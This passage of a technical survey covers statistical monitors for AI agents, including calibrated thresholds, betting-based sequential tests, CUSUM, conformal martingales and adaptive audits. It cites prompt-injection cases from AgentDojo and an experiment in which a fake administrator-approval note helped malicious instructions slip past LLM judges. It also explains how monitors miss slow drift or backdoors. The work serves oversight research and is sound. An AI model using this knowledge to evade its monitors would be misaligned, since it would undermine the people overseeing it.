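A calibrated threshold gives no such protection when the population changes. If d is the total variation distance between the distributions of the highest values in deployed and recorded acceptable runs, the limit on the average false-alarm rate rises from α to α + d. Suppose chart requests make up 3% of a customer-support agent's deployed work, but the recorded runs include none. With α = 1%, the overall limit rises to 4%, and users who ask for charts may get a false alarm almost every time.

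Longer tasks also change the population of runs. With a true flag rate of 4%, the flag monitor's false-alarm rate rises from 1.7% over 25 steps to 9.8% over 105, so recordings of short runs would understate the rate on long ones. A threshold set from recordings is justified only for runs like the recorded ones, unlike a threshold set from Ville's inequality.

This matters more in some cases than in others. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a robot monitor on successful runs of familiar tasks and applies it to new ones. The assumption then holds only approximately, but the scores of successful runs looked similar on both. Calibration did not carry over in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), where a calibrated method outputs a set of plausible labels for each input. On datasets other than the calibration dataset, the set was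 empty for at least 96% of inputs in all 12 tests, so the operator would have to recalibrate.

Some monitors continuously adjust the threshold to keep the observed alarm rate on target. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that this works under any change of population, but that the threshold also adjusts to a fault that develops slowly, so the alarm rate stays on target and the fault goes unnoticed.

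### Single thresholds against sequential tests

If recordings can make any statistic valid, an operator might not need a likelihood ratio. Schirmer and colleagues tested this with two monitors that raise an alarm whenever the raw verifier score falls below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold by conformal risk control in one and by the upper confidence bound in the other, then compared both with e-valuator, using its theoretical and its calibrated threshold.

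The experiments used three kinds of data. A process reward model scored each step of solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B to problems from the MATH dataset. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, gave the probability that a conversation was safe after each turn of conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies. A small model trained on FineHarm, a dataset of single replies, scored those replies token by token.

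Every monitor kept its false alarms within the limits except e-valuator with the theoretical threshold on Mistral-7B. On MATH, the upper-confidence-bound monitor and calibrated e-valuator had similar power, and conformal risk control had more power than the upper-confidence-bound monitor, as expected from its weaker guarantee. Calibrated e-valuator had the highest power on the provoked conversations, and the single thresholds had the highest power on FineHarm.

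The single thresholds raised alarms earlier on all three datasets. On MATH, they flagged incorrect solutions about halfway through, while both versions of e-valuator took much longer. Average delay favours monitors that miss difficult cases, because it includes only the failures each monitor catches. Suppose one monitor catches 50 failures, all at the halfway point, and another catches the same 50 then and 20 more when the run is 90% complete. The second monitor is better, but its average delay is 61% of the run instead of 50%. This may partly explain why Sadhuka and colleagues found e-valuator faster than a calibrated raw score on MATH, although the agents and verifiers also differed.

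The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of monitor. Power was close to 100% on FineHarm, whose verifier was trained for the task, but stayed below 80% with Llama Guard. Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the process reward model with the lowest token probability in each of Mistral-7B's steps, which takes almost no computation. This reduced power from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit of about 30%.

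Their method for limiting missed detections can also use either conformal risk control or the upper confidence bound. It selects the least sensitive threshold that meets the limit on recorded failures. A shortage of failures may be one reason strict limits caused more false alarms for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Mistral-7B. Claude Haiku 4.5 fails 10% of the problems, so 500 recordings would contain about 50 failures. That is fewer than the 59 needed for a 5% limit with 95% confidence, so the monitor would have to flag every run. The same number of Mistral-7B recordings would contain about 370 failures.

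An operator can also calibrate one threshold to limit false alarms and another to limit missed detections. If the second threshold is no more sensitive than the first, it meets both limits. When each limit has 95% confidence, they hold together with at least 90% confidence. If the second threshold is more sensitive, the recordings don't support both limits at once, and the operator needs a better score, more recordings or looser limits.

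### The alarm unit

A calibrated threshold limits the false-alarm rate for the unit used in calibration, such as an attempt, but the operator may care about a different unit, such as a task. Suppose a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate on each attempt, and the system attempts every task ten times. If the attempts are independent, an acceptable task triggers at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that the rate per attempt doesn't determine the rate per task. The rate per task can be anything from 5%, if all ten attempts trigger alarms together, to 50%, if no two ever do. Recording more separate attempts cannot narrow this range.

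The solution is to calibrate on whole tasks, using each task's highest value over its ten attempts. For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, this takes 59 tasks, or 590 attempts. If the attempts were known to be independent, the operator could hold each one to 0.51% and would need 585 attempts. Calibrating by task requires only five more attempts, and it remains valid when the attempts are related.

### An audit of activation monitors

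Gao applied these rules to probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Researchers usually judge a probe by its AUC, which doesn't require a threshold. Before testing, Gao fixed thresholds for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% with 95% confidence. The table shows the results for monitors that combine activations with information from the visible text.

| Data | What the monitor predicts | Acceptable units for calibration | AUC | False alarms and detections, 5% limit | False alarms and detections, 10% limit |
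|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | 69 | 0.96 | 0.7% and 64% | 2.3% and 74% |
| LASR | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | 372 | 0.93 | 2.4% and 72% | 9.1% and 78% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 100 | 0.80 | 0% and 2.6% | 20% and 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

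The calibration worked on the first two datasets. At the 5% limit, adding activations to the text-based monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR. Neither combined monitor reached the 80% detection rate that Gao had required in advance. Gao had seen earlier results on both datasets, so these two tests were less strict than the agent tests.

AgentDojo tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Gao's monitors examined the agent immediately after it read such a result. The unit for alarms was a case, which consisted of ten attempts. The test contained 75 cases with at least one safe attempt and 38 with at least one unsafe attempt; 31 cases had both and are included in both totals.

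At the 10% limit, the activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases (18.7%), and the text-based and combined monitors each raised them in 15 (20.0%). The activation monitor's threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration values. If the calibration and test cases were independent draws from one continuous distribution, that threshold would produce about four false alarms on average, and the probability of 14 or more would be 0.0017. Gao concludes that the two sets came from different distributions.

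That probability may be too low, because the cases are probably not independent. Each case pairs a user's task with a planted instruction, and AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks for the 583 cases in Gao's three splits, or about six cases per task. At the extreme, if all six cases for a task always scored alike, a gap this large would occur roughly 6% of the time. The calibration missed its stated limit under either explanation, since a change of population would violate its assumption that the cases share a distribution, and clustering would violate its assumption that they are independent.

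The false-alarm rate stayed within the 5% limit on AgentDojo, but the monitors caught only one or two of the 38 unsafe cases. A variant that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUC of 0.92 for single attempts, yet it caught none of the unsafe cases at the 5% limit and four at 10%. A monitor can have a high AUC because it ranks ordinary cases well, but a strict threshold depends on the few acceptable cases with the highest scores.

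ST-WebAgentBench had 23 acceptable calibration units, too few to limit the false-alarm rate to 5%, which needs 59, or to 10%, which needs 29. Gao's rule therefore set an infinite threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Counting steps instead of units would have hidden the shortage, since the test set contained 2,237 monitored steps but only 28 acceptable units. The 23 units would have been enough for conformal risk control, which needs 19 to limit the rate to 5% on average, but the true rate would have had a 31% chance of exceeding 5%.

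Both agent tests used one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and read one of its layers. AgentDojo had 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required, and covered one type of attack. With 14 alarms in 75 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the alarm rate is 10.6% to 29.3%. The results also depended heavily on the number of attempts. When Gao recalibrated for a single attempt per case, the text-based monitor's false-alarm rate at the 10% limit was 8.8%. Its detection rate ranged from 5% to 94% across ten such tests. The audit therefore shows that calibrated thresholds can fail on agent data, but not how often.

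### A limit for each task type or user group

AgentDojo's tasks come from four suites, each with its own set of tools. At the 5% limit, the text-based monitor raised two false alarms, both in the Slack suite. Its false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% in Slack. Slack had only 14 acceptable cases, so the 95% confidence interval for its rate is wide, from about 2% to 43%. All the correct detections at this limit were also in Slack, so the monitor raised no alarms in the other three suites.

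Average and high-confidence guarantees both concern a run drawn from the whole pool, so neither prevents this. The standard remedy is to calibrate each group separately, and *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the proof. If recorded and new runs are exchangeable within a group, the ranking argument applies within that group. Separate thresholds also remain valid under some changes in the population of runs. If Slack tasks double their share of the work, a pooled threshold may fail, but the Slack threshold still holds as long as the Slack tasks themselves stay the same.

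Each group then needs the minimum number of recordings. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, four suites need 59 acceptable runs each, or 86 each if all four limits must hold together with 95% confidence. The earlier example's 60 combinations would need 3,540 runs, or 1,140 if each limit only had to hold on average. According to *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), thresholds from small groups vary widely, and no method can guarantee a limit for every individual case without assumptions about the distribution. Groups can overlap, as when an operator wants limits both for each suite and for each type of user. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives a method for this if the operator names the groups in advance.

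When the monitor can't tell which group a run belongs to, the operator can apply the strictest group threshold to every run. This tests a composite null with one member per group. It limits false alarms in every group, but the group whose acceptable runs look most alarming determines how much misbehaviour the monitor misses in the other groups.

### Certificates for blocked actions

Some guardrails block individual actions before they take effect instead of raising an alarm about the run. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced*, proves a safety certificate for such gates, which use a language model or classifier to judge each proposed action. The certificate limits missed violations but not how often the gate blocks acceptable actions. It also rests on a population assumption, here that the recorded violations are exchangeable with the violations the agent proposes in deployment.

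Ray's basic version keeps the probability of an unsafe run below δ over H steps by limiting the chance of missing a violation at each step to δ/H. With a 5% limit on unsafe runs and 20 steps, the limit per step is 0.25%, which requires at least 399 recorded violations. Calibrating on whole runs removes the factor of 20, so 19 recorded runs could be enough, but they must be exchangeable with deployed runs.

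In Ray's experiment, 23 judges scored 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones from AgentDojo. At a 5% limit, calibration led every judge to block everything, because each half of the data contained only 17 or 18 malicious instructions, fewer than the required 19. At a 10% limit, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions and blocked 78% of the ordinary ones.

An attacker can change the population deliberately. Ray inserted a short note claiming an administrator's approval into the text that the judges saw. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the share of malicious instructions missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. If an attacker can raise the chance of a miss by at most η per step at any threshold, the limit on unsafe runs becomes δ + Hη. The operator can restore the original limit by calibrating more strictly, but only with a proven value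 of η below δ/H. Ray's experiment doesn't provide one because Ray tested only one note at one threshold.

The gate can also change the population, because an agent may try something else after a blocked action. Ray ran 389 tasks with and without a gate. With a three-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five only with it. With a seven-billion-parameter judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. A monitor that stops the run at its first alarm avoids this problem if the agent doesn't know about the monitor, because nothing before the alarm depends on the threshold. A gate that lets the run continue needs recordings made with the gate in place, and those may no longer be representative once the operator changes the threshold.

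## Tests of a violation rate and of change from a baseline

A threshold set from recorded runs is justified only while new runs resemble the old ones. A rate null avoids this assumption. Each step has a loss L between 0 and 1, where 0 means no violation and 1 means the most serious kind. The null is that the expected loss of the next step, given everything that has happened so far, is at most θ:

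E[L | past] ≤ θ.

An operator can apply the same null to whole tasks instead of steps.

### Betting on the next loss

Before each loss, the monitor chooses a bet b between 0 and 1/θ. It then multiplies the evidence by

1 + b(L − θ).

This multiplier can't be negative, because L is at least 0 and b is at most 1/θ. Since b is fixed before the loss, the expected multiplier given the past is 1 + b(E[L | past] − θ), which is at most 1 under the null. The evidence is therefore a test supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies.

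The flag monitor is a special case of the betting form. With θ = 2% and b = 4.08, a loss of 1 multiplies the evidence by 5 and a loss of 0 multiplies it by 0.918. The betting form also accepts partial losses. For example, a violation with a loss of 0.5 multiplies the evidence by about 2.96.

The proof doesn't assume that steps are independent or that tasks stay the same. When the customer-support agent runs code to draw a chart, it commits no violation, so the loss is 0 and the evidence falls. The limit can also vary between tasks, as long as the operator sets it before seeing the loss.

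A poor choice of b reduces the test's power but doesn't affect its validity. Against an agent that commits violations on 10% of steps, the growth rate is 0.084 for b = 4.08, 0.072 for b = 2 and 0.037 for b = 10. At b = 15 the evidence shrinks on average, even though the agent's violation rate is five times the limit. An operator who doesn't know the right bet can split the initial stake equally between four bets. The total is always at least a quarter of what the best bet alone would have earned, and splitting the stake delays an alarm by about 16 steps in this example.

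If the null concerns whole tasks, the test monitors a deployed agent rather than a single run. If the null allows violations on at most 1% of tasks and the agent commits one on 5%, the test takes about 110 tasks to raise an alarm, even with the best bet.

Each of those tasks needs a label. Reviewers can label a random tenth of the steps and the test remains valid on those steps, but the estimated time to an alarm in the flag example rises from 55 steps to about 550. They can't review only the steps that look suspicious, because the expected loss on those steps may exceed θ even for an acceptable agent.

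### Fewer assumptions, at a price

Wang and Ramdas (2021) argue in *False discovery rate control with e-values* that e-values can rest on weaker assumptions than p-values. A p-value requires the whole distribution of the test statistic under the null, including its tails, whereas an e-value requires only a bound on an average. Their example is a trader who changes strategy every month in response to the market. The null is that each month's expected ratio of payoff to investment, given the past, is at most 1. A useful p-value is hard to construct here, but the product of the monthly ratios is an e-value.

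The argument applies to e-values built from such bounds, not to likelihood ratios, which remain sensitive to small errors in the null.

Another of their examples shows that weaker assumptions can delay detection. If the null is only that a score X is symmetric about zero, then exp(λX − λ²X²/2) is an e-value for any λ, whether or not the scores are normal. No single score can multiply the evidence by more than 1.65, whereas a score of 5.2 multiplied the earlier normal likelihood ratio by about 110. But if misbehaving agents' scores are normal with mean 1 and variance 1, the best growth rate is 0.25 instead of 0.5, so an alarm takes about 18 steps instead of nine. Wang and Ramdas likewise note that p-values are often more powerful when the model behind them is correct.

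### When a judge supplies the labels

Human labels are expensive, so operators often use a language model as a judge. Suppose an agent commits violations on 1% of steps, and the judge catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 3% of acceptable steps. The judge then flags

0.90 × 1% + 0.03 × 99% = 3.87%

of steps. A test of "at most 2%" on these flags has a false null, although the agent is well within the limit. With the flag monitor's fixed bet, the false-alarm limit rises from 1% to about 24%. A test that learns its bet from earlier steps does worse, because it eventually finds a bet that exploits the gap between 3.87% and 2%. A false alarm is then certain, after roughly 650 steps with the best bet.

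The solution is to convert the limit on violations into a limit on flags. If the judge catches a share s of violations and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable steps, the matching limit is

sθ + f(1 − θ) = 0.90 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% = 4.74%.

This correction slows detection. When an agent has a 10% violation rate, the judge flags 11.7% of its steps, and the evidence takes about 119 steps to reach 100, compared with 55 for a perfect judge.

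The corrected limit is valid only if the operator knows s and f or uses safe upper bounds for both. If f is really 5%, even an agent that never commits a violation exceeds the 4.74% limit and eventually triggers an alarm. If f is really 1%, an agent can commit violations on 4.2% of steps without exceeding it.

Measured error rates can be far from the assumed ones. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, first assumed a judge that caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 2% of healthy cases. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested as the judge on 161 labelled prompts, it caught 54.8% of failures (95% confidence interval 44% to 65%) and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy cases (2% to 13%). If these rates applied to each step, the upper ends of both intervals would give a safe flag limit of about 14%. An agent with a 10% violation rate would be flagged on about 10% of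 steps, which is below that limit, so the test would have no power against it. The judge caught all 21 cases in which an agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of cases with corrupted context, so s depends on which violations occur.

A small random sample of human labels can correct the judge without assuming its error rates. GLIDE's *Monitors*, part of the documentation for a Python library, describes a method from *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). For each batch of data, the estimated violation rate is

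human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled steps − judge's rate on labelled steps).

The two judge rates have the same expected value, so the judge's errors cancel on average. The weight λ has to come from earlier batches, for the same reason that a bet must be set before its loss is observed.

The reduction in variance can be small when violations are rare. For the judge above and a violation rate of 1%, the best λ is about 0.23. Even with unlimited judge labels, the variance falls by only 20%, as if reviewers had labelled 125 steps instead of 100. At λ = 1, the variance would be triple that from reviewers' labels alone, because most of the judge's flags are wrong.

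### Tracking the loss relative to a baseline

An operator may not know what violation rate to allow, but may have data from a period when the system worked well. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test the null hypothesis that the expected loss in deployment is at most the baseline loss plus a tolerance. They compute an upper confidence bound on the baseline loss and a lower bound on the deployed loss, with the lower bound holding at all times. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If each bound fails with probability at most α/2, the false-alarm rate is at most α.

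This test separates harmful from harmless change, as far as the chosen loss measures harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and tested for a 10-point rise in its error rate under several kinds of distortion. Over 50 runs, only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks to people like one of the mildest distortions. In a second experiment, a model produced sets of labels designed to include the right one 90% of the time. Of three intensities of fog added to the images, only the highest consistently reduced this coverage by more than the permitted five points.

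Uncertainty about the baseline adds to the tolerance. In the simulations, estimating the baseline from 1,000 examples added a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, the lower bound therefore had to exceed the measured baseline error by about 7.5 points to trigger an alarm.

When the loss drifts over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas test a null hypothesis about its average since monitoring began. A burst of violations can be consistent with this null but not with the conditional null. For example, an agent with 1,000 clean steps followed by 25 steps with a 50% chance of a violation has an average rate of 1.2%, so it satisfies a 2% limit on the average. Some betting-based bounds assume a constant mean, so for drifting data Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound that adapts to the observed variance.

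GLIDE warns that the average also responds slowly after a long good record. If the violation rate jumps from 1% to 10% after 100 weekly batches, the overall average takes 13 weeks to pass 2%. If the jump comes after only ten batches, it takes two weeks. Averaging only recent batches speeds up detection, but the original error bound covers only the full average, so the operator needs a new bound for the shorter windows.

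### Conformal test martingales

Some tests use "no change" as the null. A conformal test martingale compares each new observation with earlier ones, using a strangeness score such as the size of a model's prediction error. The p-value is the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score, with ties broken at random. If the observations are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data.

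The monitor then bets against uniformity. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use multipliers of the form

1 + e(p − 0.5),

where e is −1, 0 or 1 and the monitor chooses it before seeing p. The average multiplier over uniform p-values is 1, so Ville's inequality applies. With e = −1, a very strange observation multiplies the evidence by almost 1.5, and at least 12 of them are needed to reach 100.

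Each observation should usually be a whole run of the agent, because steps within a run are not exchangeable. The first step normally differs from the tenth even when nothing is wrong.

A standard conformal martingale doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless change. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a slow drift that barely affected a classifier's accuracy and another that seriously reduced it, and the martingales behaved similarly in both. When a harmful shift was present from the first observation, the evidence never grew, because the shifted data were exchangeable with one another. Even when 100 good observations came first, the martingale failed in many of the 50 runs to detect a shift that lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

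Prinster and colleagues weight the calibration data so that the monitor can tolerate a change in the inputs. Suppose chart requests rise from 3% to 30% of an agent's work. Each chart request in the calibration data then gets a weight of 10, and every other request a weight of about 0.72, so that the weighted data match the new mix. The null is that these weights are correct and that the relationship between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. A second martingale uses only the inputs and triggers the reweighting. If both martingales eventually raise an alarm, the likely cause is an input shift too large for reweighting to correct. If only the main one does, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

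They tested this on data from a US survey of medical spending, with 3,000 test points, a change after the 500th and 200 random seeds. The change was harmless, because the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least as often as intended. The standard martingale raised unnecessary alarms, and the weighted one did not. For harmful changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, they compared average delays with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, at a false-alarm limit of 1%:

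| Dataset | Weighted conformal martingale | Risk tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 observations | 537 observations |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

Rejecting the null is easier with the martingale because evidence of any departure from it is enough, whereas risk tracking requires evidence that the loss has risen and must allow for uncertainty about the baseline.

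The weighted martingale only partly separates harmful from harmless change. It bets on unusually large p-values as well as small ones, so a change that made predictions more accurate could also trigger an alarm. Because it estimates the weights from the data, an alarm may mean only that the estimate is poor. The first four versions of *WATCH* also omitted an assumption that the theory needs, about how each observation may depend on the order of earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues now give a counterexample with three observations. The assumption holds for the null in their experiments, so the omission does not affect those results.

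### Audits that tolerate a stated change

The test by Richter and colleagues compares behaviour scores from a reference model and the current model, and it allows the two distributions to differ by up to ε. For each prompt, it multiplies the evidence by

(1 + φ(reference score) − φ(current score)) / exp(ε),

where φ is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts to tell the two models apart. Under the null, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε).

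They fine-tuned three aligned models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. With a 5% false-alarm limit and 2,000 samples per test, they detected almost 80% of the Llama 3 versions, even among those closest to the original. When they compared each aligned model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%, which means at most one false alarm in 24 repetitions.

The tests with a tolerance are harder to interpret because ε is an estimate. Richter and colleagues set the strictest tolerance, 0.0038, to the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. At low tolerances, the test detected all five versions of Llama 3 they had trained on unrelated tasks. In two cases where the tolerance should have covered the difference, three of 24 tests raised an alarm. If the true alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms would occur about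 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a fault. A more serious problem is that the estimated distances for some models kept growing as the network received more training data. A tolerance based on too little data may therefore be smaller than the operator intended.

In another experiment, the current model was a much better translator than the reference, with an average score of 0.297 on a standard translation measure, compared with 0.168. The test still raised an alarm in nearly every run after 100 samples, so it doesn't distinguish improvement from harm. A directional version could bet on the difference D between the current and reference scores for the same prompt, where higher scores mean worse behaviour. The multiplier 1 + b(D − ε), with b between 0 and 1/(1 + ε), is valid if the expected difference given the past is at most ε, and an improvement only lowers the evidence. Neither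 version would reliably find a backdoor that ordinary prompts never activate.

Tests of change from a baseline don't detect a problem that was already in the baseline. If the reference agent leaks customer data on 10% of tasks, an agent that leaks at the same rate hasn't changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that their method also works with an absolute limit, such as an alarm when accuracy falls below 80%. An absolute limit doesn't depend on the baseline, but the operator has to decide what rate is acceptable.

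### Detecting a change that comes late

The tests described so far react slowly if an agent behaves well for a long time before it changes. In the flag example, an acceptable agent lowers the log evidence by about 0.051 per step. After 200 steps the log evidence is around −10, so an alarm takes roughly 180 further steps once the agent starts to misbehave.

CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954, resets the evidence to 1 whenever the evidence falls below 1. With this reset, the flag monitor takes at most about 62 steps on average to raise an alarm after a change, however late the change comes. But an unlimited run is certain to produce a false alarm eventually, so the guarantee is about the average time to a false alarm, called the average run length.

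A related method, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, makes this guarantee easy to prove. Start a new monitor at every step and let R be the sum of their evidence. At each step, R becomes (R + 1) times the new multiplier. If the agent is acceptable, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so R grows by at most 1 per step on average. The expected value of R at the alarm is therefore at most the expected number of steps until the alarm. Since R is at least the threshold c when the alarm sounds,

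average run length ≥ c.

CUSUM uses the largest of these monitors' values instead of their sum, so it never raises an alarm earlier than the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure and has the same guarantee. For the flag monitor with c = 100, the average run length is between 100 and 505 steps for Shiryaev–Roberts and about 3,200 for CUSUM.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extend this guarantee to composite nulls. An e-detector is a nonnegative process whose expected value at any stopping time, when no change has occurred, is at most the expected stopping time. The betting multipliers 1 + b(L − θ) can form an e-detector, so an operator can monitor a violation rate without modeling the agent. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, notes that a weighted average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so an operator can combine e-detectors designed for changes of different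 sizes. For increases in a model's loss, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected detection delay depends inversely on the size of the increase.

An average run length is a weaker guarantee than a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. With an average run length of 3,200 steps, the operator should expect about eight false alarms in 25,000 steps. A monitor can also meet a guaranteed average of c by raising a false alarm immediately half the time and after 2c steps otherwise. The weaker guarantee can allow faster detection. When Prinster and colleagues applied the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure to their weighted martingales with an average run length of 20,000, the delays in the table fell to 102, 156 and 143 observations.

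The monitor can still limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm if it divides its initial stake among the possible starting points instead of giving each one a full unit. With 1,000 starting points and equal shares, the flag monitor keeps the total false-alarm probability below 1%, but it needs about 137 steps to detect a change at any of those points, compared with an estimated 55 for a full stake.

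### CUSUM monitors for language-model agents

Most recent CUSUM monitors for language models have false-alarm rates that are measured rather than guaranteed. Dubey uses echo-state networks, recurrent networks with fixed random internal weights and a trained output layer. Dubey trains them on healthy runs to predict the next step's telemetry, such as the text produced, the model's uncertainty and the tools used. CUSUM accumulates the prediction errors, and the alarm threshold is a high quantile of the largest CUSUM values reached in healthy validation runs.

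On simulated telemetry, this monitor detected 70.7% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, averaged over five random seeds. Dubey bases no claims about deployment on these figures. In one set of real runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%). In another set, with more random sampling, the false-alarm rate was 36%, even though the threshold was set using similar runs. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on another, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and ranked failures no better than chance. Changing the model is not misbehaviour, so the monitor doesn't separate harmless from harmful change.

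Some failures can be detected without a statistical null. Dubey also recalculated each run's stated total from the tool results the agent had received. This check caught 60% of failures in the same real runs, with no false alarms on the 63 healthy ones, but it works only where software can verify the answer.

Two more monitors rely on calibration. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) uses betting multipliers to detect repetitive text, but states that the usual guarantee does not hold because the monitor resets and the score depends on its own history. *Behavioural self-monitoring for autonomous earth observation agents* (2026) uses simulated clean data to set one threshold for all its CUSUM monitors, with a target of a 5% chance that any of them raises a false alarm.

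### Audits that choose their own cases

An auditor looking for the kinds of task on which a system is weakest chooses each case based on earlier results, which invalidates a conventional test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* handles this with a null hypothesis it calls the model's null, under which every subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of the population has an average score of at least q.

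At each step, the auditor picks a subgroup of at least that size, draws a random case from it and scores the system's answer. Suppose q is 85% and the alternative is 60%. A wrong answer multiplies the evidence by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67, and a right answer by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71. Under the null, the chance of a right answer is at least 85% in any subgroup the auditor picks, so the expected multiplier given the past is at most 1. This is the conditional-mean null again, with wrong answers as losses and θ = 15%. The auditor can therefore choose subgroups freely and stop at any time.

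The cases must be drawn at random. An auditor who picks the hardest cases by hand may be testing a group smaller than ε, which the null doesn't cover. If a language model generates the cases, the conclusion applies to the population that model generates, which may differ from real users' requests.

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated answers that were less accurate in chemistry. The minimum subgroup size and the false-alarm limit were both 5%, and each of the 100 repetitions allowed up to 250 labelled cases. The adaptive auditor retrained a set of small neural networks after every label to predict where the system would fail. It had the most power when the test learned its alternative from the data and divided its stake among possible starting points, since an auditor may need time to find a weakness. An auditor who already knew the weak subgroup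 could reject the null after 15 to 25 cases.

The second experiment examined a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human annotations for 81 notes in 28 categories gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the annotators 88% of the time overall, above the limit of 83%, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories without advance information about which they were. Among the adaptive versions of the test, the same one again had the most power.

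A system passes the audit if the test rejects the other null hypothesis, that this auditor will find a failure within a budget of m cases. No valid test can reject it with probability above α before case m, because the auditor might still find a failure until then. In the simulations, auditors who sampled evenly across known groups or relied on a model trained in advance often passed systems that had a weakness in chemistry.
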